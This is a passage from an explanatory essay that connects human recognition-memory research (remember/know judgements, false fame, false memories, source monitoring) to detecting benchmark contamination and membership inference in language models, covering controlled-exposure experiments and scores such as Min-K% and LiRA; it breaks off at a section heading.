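A more direct method is to ask participants how they recognized an item. In the remember/know task, which Endel Tulving introduced in 1985, participants who call an item "old" then say whether they remember specific details of seeing it or just know that it's old. If "remember" responses come from recollection and "know" responses from familiarity, counting them measures both. This assumes that people can tell the two apart by introspection and that "remember" doesn't just mean "very sure".

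A single strength with two criteria can produce the same responses. Suppose someone says "know" to strengths between 0.5 and 1.5 and "remember" to anything stronger. With a standard deviation of 1, items with a mean strength of 1 get 31% "remember" responses and 38% "know" responses. Items with a mean strength of 2 get 69% and 24%. If further study raised the mean from 1 to 2, it would seem to have increased recollection and reduced familiarity, although it only increased strength.

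Wixted and Stretch (2004), in *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments*, credit John Dunn with showing that this kind of model is fully compatible with the findings people had cited against it. Pratte and Rouder (2012), in *Assessing the Dissociability of Recollection and Familiarity in Recognition Memory*, give the example of two well-known experiments. Deeper processing at study seemed to affect mainly "remember" responses, while a match in an item's appearance between study and test seemed to affect mainly "know" responses. An equal-variance model reproduced this pattern almost exactly, with deeper processing changing sensitivity and the match in appearance mostly moving the criteria.

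Gardiner and Java reported in 1990 that words drew more "remember" responses than non-words, while non-words drew more "know" responses than words. This result seemed harder to explain with a single process, and later researchers tried to replicate it because it favoured two processes without any need for model fitting. *Revisiting the remember–know task* reports that they failed. The paper notes that other evidence for two processes remains, including ROC shapes and response speed, but that these findings also have single-process explanations.

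### One process or two

Pratte and Rouder also ran three experiments that combined a treatment meant to help recollection (making words more meaningful at study) with one meant to help familiarity (keeping features such as the font the same at test). They used Yonelinas's model to estimate both processes in every combination. If a single strength determines both estimates, plotting recollection against familiarity should put all the conditions on one rising curve. Two separate processes could produce points off that curve.

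A conventional analysis seemed to support two processes, since the match in appearance affected only familiarity. But conventional analyses average over participants or items, which understates the uncertainty in the estimates. When Pratte and Rouder modelled the differences between people and between words directly, the evidence for separate effects weakened, and the estimates of familiarity and recollection rose and fell together. They concluded that one process was the simpler account. However, if better study improves both processes, their estimates could also lie on a single curve, so the result doesn't rule out two processes.

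Their argument also weakens a common kind of evidence from group comparisons. On a bent curve, a loss of strength can show up mostly in one estimate when memory is good and mostly in the other when it is poor. So if ageing reduces estimated recollection but not familiarity, that doesn't by itself show that the two are different systems.

John Wixted took a middle position. In *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007), he argued that direct comparisons overwhelmingly favoured signal detection theory over a model with all-or-none recollection. But Wixted and Stretch had already pointed out that a single memory strength can come from more than one process. People could combine what they recollect with how familiar the item feels, and compare the total with a criterion. No individual "old" response would then be a pure measure of either recollection or familiarity.

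On this view recollection comes in degrees. Mickes, Wais and Wixted, in *Recollection Is a Continuous Process*, found that people's accuracy about where they had met an item rose gradually with their confidence. If recollection were all-or-none, they would be highly accurate when confident and at chance otherwise. Recollection might still be just a name for strong memory, so Ingram, Mickes and Wixted (2012), in *Recollection Can Be Weak and Familiarity Can Be Strong*, asked participants for the colour and screen position in which they had studied each word. Hesitant "remember" responses came with lower old/new accuracy than confident "know" responses, but higher accuracy about colour and position. A single memory strength can't easily explain that reversal, which is good evidence that people retrieve two kinds of information, even if both come in degrees.

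Lopsided curves have another explanation that needs no recollection at all. In the mixture model, which Jang and colleagues tested alongside the other two, participants encode some of the studied items well and others poorly, perhaps because their attention wandered. If a share λ of the items gains *d'* and the rest gain nothing,

$$H = \lambda\,\Phi(d' - c) + (1 - \lambda)\,\Phi(-c)$$

With a λ of 0.6 and a *d'* of 2, the hit rate is 0.57 at a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and 0.94 at a false-alarm rate of 0.84. The z-ROC slope between those points is about 0.67, even though the well-encoded items, the missed items and the lures all have the same variance. So a lopsided ROC doesn't establish that anyone recollected anything. (Yonelinas's model is mathematically close to this one. It puts the recollected items so far to the right that they pass any criterion, and gives the others some familiarity.)

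Newer studies have tried to find tasks for which the models make opposite predictions. Dobbins (2023), in *Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry*, fitted the unequal-variance and dual-process models to ordinary old/new responses and used them to predict how well people would pick the new item out of three. The unequal-variance model predicts that a more lopsided ROC curve should go with worse choices, because greater variation among old items makes some of them seem newer than the new item. The dual-process model predicts better choices, because people can rule out the old items they recollect. Two experiments supported the dual-process prediction, and Dobbins concluded that the unequal-variance model is invalid. That conclusion seems too strong, because Jang and colleagues reached the opposite one with a different forced-choice test, and some evidence suggests that people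 use different information when looking for new items than when looking for old ones.

Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022), in *Recognition Memory*, still hold that recollection and familiarity are separable in both behaviour and the brain, as Yonelinas (2002) argued in *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* after reviewing thirty years of research. *Memory's double take* extends the dual-process model to working memory, where it fitted the data well. *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures*, by contrast, calls the two leading models alternative formulations of the same data. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* uses electrical recordings from the brain because the question has been hard to settle with behavioural data alone. The dispute is unresolved, but the case for two kinds of information looks stronger than the case for all-or-none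 recollection, although the shape of an ROC is weak evidence for either.

### Patient Y.R. and lookalike lures

Researchers can also separate familiarity from recollection by studying people with brain damage. Many researchers think recollection depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Holdstock and colleagues (2002) tested Y.R., a patient with hippocampal damage, on her memory for pictures of objects, using lures that closely resembled the studied pictures. Y.R. did badly when judging the pictures one at a time, but performed within the range of healthy people when each studied picture appeared together with its own lures.

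Familiarity can explain both results if some pictures feel more familiar than others for reasons unrelated to study. Suppose the studied picture of a mug is on average only half a standard deviation more familiar than its lookalike. Judged one at a time, with equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is Φ(0.25), or 60%. In a side-by-side choice between the two, whatever makes mugs of that kind feel familiar affects both pictures and largely cancels. If Δ is the difference in mean familiarity and ρ is the correlation between the two pictures' familiarity,

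$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

With Δ at 0.5, accuracy is 64% with no correlation and 87% with a correlation of 0.9. Accuracy rises because the comparison removes most of the noise, not because the memory is better.

Migo and colleagues tested this explanation in healthy volunteers in 2009. When participants relied on familiarity alone, they did worse than usual on yes/no tests and on forced-choice tests in which the lure resembled a different studied picture. They did about as well as usual when the lure resembled the studied picture shown beside it. On the yes/no test, participants mostly rejected lookalikes by recollecting the original and noticing a difference. Westerberg, Paller and colleagues found a pattern like Y.R.'s in people with mild cognitive impairment, which is often an early stage of Alzheimer's disease. These people's memory problems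 appeared on a yes/no test with similar lures but not on a forced-choice test.

The evidence from patients is less consistent than Y.R.'s case suggests. Bayley and colleagues (2008) and Jeneson and colleagues (2010) found no forced-choice advantage in other people with hippocampal damage. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* describes patients with apparently selective hippocampal damage who lost both recollection and familiarity, though they may have had further damage that scans missed. *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory*, a study of nine patients, found that loss of recollection correlated with shrinkage of the hippocampus, and loss of familiarity with shrinkage of the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex. When the researchers instead grouped the same patients by which region was clearly damaged, hippocampal damage was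 associated with loss of both recollection and familiarity.

The statistical point does not depend on how the hippocampus works. A familiarity score that is nearly useless for judging items one at a time may work well for comparing each item with its own close variant. For example, an evaluator could compare the original pencil problem with a version that has 20 boxes, as long as that version was not also in the training data.

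### False fame

People often misjudge why something feels familiar. In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), Jacoby, Kelley and colleagues asked participants to read a list of names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and told them that none of the names were famous. Later the participants saw a second list, which mixed names from the first with famous names and new non-famous ones, and judged whether each name was famous.

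On an immediate test, participants were less likely to judge a non-famous name famous if they had read it earlier than if it was new, because they could recollect reading it and so rule it out. A day later, the difference reversed. The name Sebastian Weisdorf still seemed familiar, but participants no longer remembered why, and fame was a plausible reason. In a related study, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley produced the same error without the delay by distracting people while they read the names.

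The fame test is in effect an exclusion test, because familiarity leads to the wrong answer and only recollection can correct it. Participants were right that they had met the name before, but they wrongly concluded from this that the person was famous. Someone measuring a model's familiarity with the pencil problem could make a similar mistake. The wording may be familiar from a forum post about a different version with a different answer. The score would then correctly indicate earlier exposure, but it would be a mistake to infer that the solution had leaked.

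### Fluency and memory

Familiarity can also arise without relevant exposure. Psychologists call the ease of processing an item fluency. Earlier study usually makes an item easier to process, so people may treat ease as a sign that they have studied it. In *An Illusion of Memory* (1989), Jacoby and Whitehouse flashed a word just before each word in a recognition test. When the flashed word matched the test word and appeared too briefly to notice, participants were more likely to call a new test word "old". When the flash was long enough to see, the effect reversed, presumably because participants then attributed the ease of reading to the flash rather than to earlier study.

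It isn't clear whether fluency (ease of processing) creates a feeling of familiarity or only influences guesses. *Repetition priming affects guessing not familiarity* finds that fluency has its effect when participants are guessing about items they have not seen. In one of its experiments, showing a word just beforehand increased "unsure" and "guess" responses, a pattern similar to the one earlier researchers had reported for "know" responses. The distinction matters for theories of human memory, but fluency can increase false alarms in either case.

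A familiarity score is most misleading when only the suspect items are easier to process for reasons other than prior exposure. Unstudied common words, for example, looked studied next to rare lures. Similarly, the short sentences and round numbers of a school maths problem could lower a language model's loss even if the model had never seen the problem.

### Remembering words that were never there

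In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott built lists of words that all relate to one missing word. A list might include "bed", "rest" and "awake" but leave out "sleep". In their first experiment, 36 students heard six such lists of 12 words each. They recalled 65% of the words on the lists and wrongly recalled the missing word 40% of the time. On a later recognition test, they called 86% of studied words and 84% of the missing words "old", but 2% of unrelated new words.

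Those rates give a *d'* of about 3.1 against the unrelated lures, which is excellent, but only about 0.1 against the missing words. The participants knew well which topics had come up but could barely tell a topic's central word, which they had not heard, from the words they had. Unrelated controls could inflate the results of a test for training data in the same way.

Asking for recollection didn't solve the problem. The second experiment used longer lists and added remember/know judgements. After lists that students had tried to recall, they said "remember" to 58% of the missing words and 57% of the studied ones. In some of these cases, a student had written "sleep" during the recall test a few minutes earlier and may have been remembering that instead of the list. But for lists without a recall test, the figures were still 38% and 41%. Lures that fit the theme of a list can apparently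 produce false recollection routinely, though it may be rare with unrelated words. Yonelinas had inferred that it was rare because he found no highly confident false alarms in his first experiment. Specific detail is therefore weaker evidence of an earlier encounter when a person could have produced it from general knowledge.

### How people work out where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay give a general account of these errors in *Source Monitoring* (1993). They argue that people infer the source of a memory from its qualities, because memories aren't labeled with their origin. These qualities include how much visual detail the memory has, whether it includes a time and place, and whether it contains traces of the effort of thinking something up. Memories of real events usually have more sensory detail than memories of imagined ones, so a vividly imagined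 event is easy to mistake for a real one. People also check whether a memory fits with other things they know, but they may skip this check if the question doesn't seem to require it.

The way a question is asked can therefore change the error rate. In an earlier experiment, Lindsay and Johnson showed participants a picture of an office, then gave some of them a written description that mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. When asked only whether each object had been in the picture, participants who had read the misleading description often said "yes" to the extra objects. The description didn't produce these errors in participants who were asked whether each object had appeared in the picture, the text, both or neither. They evidently had enough information to identify the source, and used it when the test required it.

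That remedy works only if the information is available. A person who finds an object familiar but remembers nothing else about it can't do better by considering more options, and a familiarity score that is a single number has the same limitation. A high score for the pencil problem could come from the benchmark's own files, a paraphrase, a thousand similar problems or unusually predictable wording. To tell these apart, a researcher needs either more evidence about the text's history or an experiment in which they control what the observer sees.

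## Experiments that control what a language model has seen

Psychologists know which words a participant has studied because they chose the list. Researchers can do the same with a language model by training it on some texts and holding back others. If they choose the training texts at random, the two sets differ only by chance in everything but exposure, so the held-back texts make ideal matched controls.

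### One look at 600 sentences

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, adapted a 1967 experiment in which the psychologist Roger Shepard tested people's memory for sentences. Orhan took 19 pretrained models with 125 million to 13 billion weights and collected sentences from blog posts too recent to be in their training data. A random 600 became study sentences and another 600 foils, or lures. Each model then trained on the study sentences one, two or three times. A trial counted as correct if the model's loss was lower on a study sentence than on a foil. This is a forced-choice test, so its accuracy estimates the AUROC.

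After a single exposure, almost all the models were close to perfect, and all of them beat Orhan's estimate for the people in Shepard's experiment.

Orhan then made the foils harder. In one experiment each foil was a paraphrase of its study sentence, and in another it differed by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". Accuracy dropped a little but stayed very high, which suggests that the models had stored the wording and not just the gist. This evidence is weaker than the first result because Orhan no longer chose at random which version the model studied. It was always the blogger's sentence, and another language model wrote the foil. Writers tend to choose the word that fits best, so a model may have favoured "obligation" before it trained on the sentence.

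Sequences of random words reduce that problem, since no sequence is more natural than another. The models also recognised these after one exposure. They even assigned a lower loss to studied random words than to new, ordinary sentences, which reversed their initial preference. But training on 600 strings of random words may have lowered the loss on random words in general, without any memory of the particular strings. Later training on news articles separated the general effect from memory. The preference for random words over sentences faded quickly, but the model still distinguished studied random sequences from new ones.

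Recall took more training than recognition. Orhan gave each model the first half of a study sentence to complete. After one exposure, the completions were far from perfect. After two, the best models did very well on ordinary sentences, and after three, most models were nearly perfect. Recall also declined much more than recognition when GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, went on to train on news articles. It dropped steeply within about ten updates and then declined slowly, though it was still above chance after 100,000.

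These results show what one exposure can do under favourable conditions. Orhan used about 20,000 runs to find the learning rates and batch sizes that produced the best memory, and tested the models right after they had trained on a few hundred sentences. These conditions don't hold for a benchmark question in ordinary training data.

### Accepting an answer before producing it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that recognition also comes before recall when models learn facts. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained models on ten paraphrases of each. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). A generation question asked for the cure. Verification questions asked whether Hoibalbali, or some wrong candidate, was the cure. The training data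 included none of these questions.

In every model family, the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to generate the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined gradually and stabilised at a higher level.

The raw scores exaggerate this gap, because a model that knows nothing gets half of the yes/no questions right if true and false candidates are equally common, but almost never guesses an invented name. Davidson and colleagues also define a corrected score, which subtracts the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. The gap remains after this correction, because verification was sometimes well above 50% while generation was still near zero.

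In a third phase, the team rewrote every paraphrase to give a new answer and continued training. The models switched to the new answer when asked to generate it. In the yes/no test, they often accepted both the new answer and the old one.

Something similar happens with real facts. The team asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a given song had held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. This looks like a source error, in which the pairing of song and position is familiar but from the wrong week. (Neighbouring weeks also have similar charts, so some of these mistakes could be reasonable guesses.)

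### Does the gap need two processes?

Davidson and colleagues argue that we should treat generation and verification as distinct capabilities, and compare them to the processes in dual-process theories. But a single strength can produce the same gap. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers. The strengths of the wrong answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the right answer's distribution is the same except that its mean is μ higher. To verify a candidate, the model checks whether its strength exceeds a criterion halfway between the two means. To generate an answer, it picks the strongest of the 1,000. Then

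$$\text{verification} = \Phi(\mu/2) \qquad\qquad \text{generation} = \int \phi(x-\mu)\,\Phi(x)^{999}\,dx$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve.

| μ | Verification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 69% | 2% |
| 2 | 84% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 76% |

As training raises μ, verification improves before generation does. If other training lowers μ from 4 to 2, verification loses 14 points and generation loses 64. The two differ because a generated answer has to beat 999 competitors, whereas a candidate in a yes/no test only has to pass the criterion.

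*Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) describes a similar account of human memory by Endel Tulving. In Tulving's account, recognition and recall draw on the same combination of stored trace and cue, but recall has a higher threshold.

Assuming that each answer has a single strength also explains the results after the update. Training on the new answer made it the strongest, so the model generated it. Nothing in the training data contradicted the old answer, so its strength could stay above the criterion for "yes".

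Verification remained good while the models trained on unrelated facts, even though their loss on the original sentences rose. This result looks harder to explain, because verification should have suffered too if it depended on that loss. However, the loss on sentences with wrong answers could have risen just as much, preserving the difference between right and wrong answers. The models also reasoned before answering, so some "yes" answers may have come from recalling the fact and checking the candidate against it. These experiments can be explained without a second process, but they don't rule one out.

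### Storing an item and profiting from it

Stronger evidence against a single memory strength would be a reversal, in which one kind of training favours one measure of memory and another kind favours the other. Magar and Schwartz (2022) found something close to this in *Data Contamination*. They mixed sentences labelled for sentiment into the training data of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, and held back similar sentences. They measured memorisation as how much more often the model could fill in the missing label for seen sentences than for unseen ones. They measured exploitation as how much more accurate the model was on seen than unseen sentences in the sentiment task, after further training on labelled examples.

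With 200 copies of each sentence, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. But memorisation didn't guarantee exploitation. When the team used 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than one.

Whether exploitation or memorisation was higher depended on when in training the model saw the labelled sentences. When they appeared in the first third, exploitation was as high as 17 points and exceeded memorisation. When they appeared in the last third, memorisation remained fairly high but exploitation vanished. Magar and Schwartz suggest that early exposure leaves an "implicit" memory, which helps with the task even when the model can't fill in the label.

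This is the best sign in these experiments that a single memory strength can't explain both measures. It isn't conclusive, because the measures come from different stages, and the further training may have taught the model to use traces that the fill-in test couldn't elicit. Late exposure also coincided with a lower learning rate, and when the researchers kept the rate constant, late exposure produced more of both effects. Whatever the explanation, a model may have benefited from seeing a benchmark answer even if it can't produce that answer on request.

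### Benchmark items at known exposure counts

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used random assignment with larger models and real benchmarks. They trained models with one billion and eight billion weights from scratch, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted benchmark questions, book passages and invented biographies into the training data for some of the models, randomly choosing whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the counts would be accurate. They also trained a matching model without the insertions for each model that had them, a comparison that isn't available to reference-model attacks on commercial models.

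The table below gives the AUROC for separating members from non-members by loss alone, using the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens. The benchmark is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

| Exposure count | MMLU questions | Biographies | Passages from little-read books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
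| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the distributions are normal with equal variances, the MMLU values correspond to a *d'* of about 0.1 after one exposure, 0.5 after four and 1.5 after 16. A *d'* of 0.1 is too small to show whether a model has seen a particular question, but it can be detected in an average over many questions. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the gap in mean loss would be a little over twice its standard error.

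Treating all the inserted MMLU questions as one group gives an AUROC of 0.67. That figure describes almost none of them, because the group mixes questions that are perfectly separated from non-members with others that look no different from non-members. The experiment deliberately produced the uneven learning that the mixture model describes.

For the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks (PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA), whereas the earlier MATH scores rose sharply only at around 100 copies. How these benchmarks are scored may explain some of the difference. For HellaSwag and PIQA, the evaluator computes the model's loss on each answer option and counts the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice, which makes the benchmark a forced-choice recognition test. MATH requires the model to write out a solution, which is closer to recall.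 PopQA fits this explanation less well because it also requires a written answer, though a short one.

Training on some questions from a benchmark usually did little to improve accuracy on its unseen questions. It can even lower accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what a blank in a sentence refers to. WinoGrande's questions come in pairs that differ slightly and have opposite answers. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large," the blank refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase. When Wei and colleagues inserted one question from each pair into the training data and tested the model on the other, accuracy was lower than on questions from pairs the model had never seen. Familiarity with the wording apparently led to the wrong answer, as in the false-fame experiments.

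Training on paraphrases of MMLU questions didn't help models answer the originals either. But models trained on paraphrased biographies could retrieve the facts in response to new prompts. Singh's arbitrary facts and the MATH problems differed in the same way when reworded.

Controls can be contaminated even with random assignment. One of the inserted benchmarks, ELLie, contains groups of questions about the same sentence, and questions from the same group were randomly assigned different exposure counts. Models trained without the insertions scored near zero on ELLie, while models trained with them scored over 50% even on questions with an exposure count of zero, because they had seen other questions from the same groups. Wei and colleagues had to discard ELLie from their analysis of exposure counts.

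### How contamination fades

The same number of exposures can have a large effect in one training run and none in another. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of small models and kept 10,000 others back. They compared the amount of training data with the "Chinchilla" rule, which recommends about 20 tokens per weight. A model with 1.6 billion weights and the recommended amount of data scored 52% on the questions it hadn't seen, 68% on those seen four times and 95% on those seen 144 times. But when a model with 124 million weights trained on 15 times the recommended amount, 12 exposures spread over the run made no detectable difference. Many recent models train on more than ten times the recommended amount.

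To measure how the effect faded, the team concentrated the exposures in one early stretch of a long training run. The gain in accuracy was still visible after the model trained on one further Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text, but it had disappeared after five, even for questions the model had seen 144 times. This forgetting required fresh text. When the model instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, its loss stayed lower on the contaminated questions than on the others.

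A larger model, OLMo-7B, behaved similarly. The team trained a partly trained copy on four whole benchmarks, four times each, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing its training for 13% of the remaining time removed 87% of that gain.

Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, a change to the weights at step *t*₁ retains this fraction of its size at step *t*₂:

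$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

In the 124-million-weight model, forgetting was faster than this formula alone predicts. Bordt and colleagues therefore used the formula as a rough guide to models they couldn't retrain. They estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates extrapolate from a small model, so "forgotten" may be too strong. The team also acknowledges that the early data shaped everything the model learned afterwards.

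Hubble supports the general picture. Models that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, and the same number of copies had less effect in a larger body of training data. The two studies' results differ on late exposure. Bordt and colleagues found the largest gains for questions whose repeats were spread evenly through training, similar to the benefit of spaced practice in people. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues found that models memorised more when all the insertions came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. The difference probably arises because Bordt and colleagues placed repeats at random, so even their "late" questions were repeated only modestly more often towards the end.

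### What an exposure is worth

How much an exposure helps a model memorise a sequence also depends on what the model has memorised before. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 ones and zeros. Because the bits were random, only exposure could make their loss low. A sequence counted as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. The probability of guessing that many is less than one in ten quadrillion, so false alarms were practically impossible.

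Some sequences appeared far more often than others. The rarer ones took longer to reach the threshold but needed fewer presentations, apparently because the model had become better at memorising by the time it learned them. To check this, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then rose much faster than it had at the start. After the switch, the largest single-layer model, with 57 million weights, memorised some sequences in one presentation.

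Larger models also needed fewer presentations, so there may be no fixed number of copies below which contamination is harmless. Frontier models might need very few, but they also train on much more text, which gives them more opportunity to forget. Nguyen and colleagues used only random bits, so the net effect on real benchmark questions is still unknown.

### Lists inside the prompt

Some researchers test a model's memory by putting a study list in the prompt and then asking which items were on it. The model's weights don't change, and the list is still in its input when it gets the question, so it can look the items up, much like a human participant who keeps the study list on the desk. Success on this test therefore doesn't show what was in the training data.

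Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, state that the studied facts in their tasks exist only in the context. They gave GPT-4.1 lists that paired objects with locations, then tested it on the studied pairs and on new combinations of the same objects and locations. As the number of pairs per object and location increased from 1 to 20, the hit rate went from 97% to 99%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 53%. The model had more trouble rejecting a new pair when its object and location had both appeared many times in the list, a pattern that also occurs in people.

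Chauvet gave a small model, Mistral 7B, a list of 48 words. When the list and the question were in the same prompt, recognition was perfect. When the list came earlier in a conversation, the model said "yes" to 46% of the listed words and 41% to 50% of new words, depending on their kind, so it could not tell them apart. In that condition, when asked for the first word, the second word and so on, the model consistently gave words from some other list. In one session they were all fruits, which Chauvet thinks came from the training data.

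## Membership inference: using likelihood as a familiarity score

The researchers in those experiments knew which texts each model had trained on. Someone who suspects that the pencil problem leaked into a commercial model's training data usually doesn't know, and has to infer it from how the model responds to the problem. Privacy researchers call this membership inference, and they call each method an attack because a successful one can reveal whose records were in the training data. Most attacks compute a score from the model's loss on a text and classify the text as a member if the score passes a threshold. In signal detection terms, the score measures familiarity and the threshold is a criterion.

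### Correcting the loss for easy text

The simplest attack guesses membership from the loss, which also depends on how predictable the text is. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested this attack on an image classifier trained on half of a set of 50,000 pictures. It was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the attack would rate as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. High loss was much more informative, since all of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members.

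Three common scores try to correct for easy text without training any new models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, give the formulas. If *L*(*x*) is the model's loss on a text *x*, and *S* is the set of the *K*% of its tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, then

$$\text{zlib} = \frac{L(x)}{\text{compressed size of } x} \qquad \text{reference} = L(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x) \qquad \text{Min-}K\% = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

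For all three, a lower score suggests membership.

The zlib score divides a text's loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, a standard program. Repetitive text compresses well, so its low loss is divided by a smaller number and counts less as evidence of membership. But zlib only detects repetition within the text, not sequences that are common in English. It can't shorten the alphabet, in which no letter repeats, so the alphabet's low loss still makes it look like a member.

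The reference score subtracts a second model's loss on the same text. Ideally, this reference model was trained on similar data that did not include the text. Such a model is hard to get because developers collect many of the same web pages. If both models were trained on the pencil problem, the subtraction removes the effect of that exposure along with the effect of the problem's predictability. Duan and colleagues found that most of the reference models they tried worked poorly.

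Min-K%, introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), scores a text by only its most surprising tokens. Most words in the pencil problem are easy to guess, but a model that wasn't trained on it can't reliably predict the numbers in "18 boxes of 24 pencils." Suppose eight tokens in a ten-token stretch have a loss of 0.1 each, and the model gives the two numbers a probability of 0.02 each. If training raises the probability of each number to 0.2, the average loss over all ten tokens drops by 0.46, but the average over the two least likely tokens drops by 2.3. The score therefore uses the tokens that exposure can affect most. A text with no surprising tokens will look like a member whether or not the model was trained on it.

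### Using each text as its own control

Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, corrects for predictability more thoroughly. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of the data, so that about half of them include any given text. For each text this produces two distributions of loss, one from the models trained with it (IN) and one from the models trained without it (OUT). The attacker fits a normal curve to each. If the target model's loss on the text is ℓ, the score is

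$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{IN}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{OUT}}(\ell)}$$

LiRA uses the likelihood ratio of signal detection theory. Psychologists estimate the lure distribution, which is the ratio's denominator, from other items, whereas LiRA estimates it from the same item, using models that never trained on that item as the control.

In this invented example, the target model has trained on a forum post in an obscure dialect but not on the pencil problem:

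| Text | Mean loss, IN | Mean loss, OUT | Standard deviation | Target model's loss | LiRA ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil problem | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Forum post | 3.30 | 3.50 | 0.10 | 3.30 | 7.4 |

Judged by raw loss, the pencil problem looks far more familiar. LiRA gives the right answer for both texts, because 1.20 is an ordinary loss for a model that hasn't seen the pencil problem, while 3.30 is unusually low for one that hasn't seen the forum post. When the two curves have the same standard deviation σ, the ratio simplifies to

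$$\log \Lambda(x) = \frac{\mu_{\text{OUT}} - \mu_{\text{IN}}}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{IN}} + \mu_{\text{OUT}}}{2} - \ell\right)$$

If rewriting a text in simpler words lowered its loss by 0.5 in every model, the target's loss and both means would fall by 0.5, and the ratio wouldn't change. So LiRA cancels out the text's own predictability, which is the counterpart of fluency in people.

The attacker still has to multiply the ratio by the prior odds. If only one candidate text in a hundred is a member, a ratio of 7.4 gives the forum post a 7% chance of being a member.

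On images, LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-alarm rates. But nobody outside a large company can afford to train a hundred copies of a frontier model to test one benchmark, so most work on language models has relied on the scores that need less compute.

### Classifiers that never query the model

The scores that need less compute seemed to work at first. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia articles about events. For any model trained between 2017 and 2023, articles from before 2017 count as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. Min-K% reached an AUROC of 0.74 with one model, and a later variant reached 0.84.

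Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, sorted the same articles into members and non-members without querying any model. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best attack had identified 43% of the members. Guessing "member" whenever every date in the text fell before 2023 identified 52%, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%. Blind methods like these beat the best published attack on all eight test sets in the paper.

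*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, found the same problem and looked at which words distinguished members from non-members. In WikiMIA, these were mostly years. In a set of recent and older books, they included "didn" and "wasn", because the two groups formatted contractions differently. Another set contained old books from Project Gutenberg, chosen so that members and non-members had similar publication dates. A classifier based on word counts still separated them almost perfectly, because the site had changed the standard notices at the start and end of each file. Its AUROC was still 0.89 after the first and last tenth of every book were removed.

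These results show that the texts differ, but an attack could also be detecting membership. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *LLM Dataset Inference* by replacing WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia passages that the developers had held out of training, while keeping the recent articles as non-members. Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.7, although the model had seen neither. When they compared real members with held-out passages from the same period, the AUROC was close to 0.5, so Min-K% was detecting the age of the articles.

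A blind classifier is therefore a necessary check on any new attack. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) reports an average hit rate of 42% at a 5% false-alarm rate on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, using only the text these models return. How much of that hit rate reflects membership depends on how closely the non-members match the members.

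### Scores on matched texts

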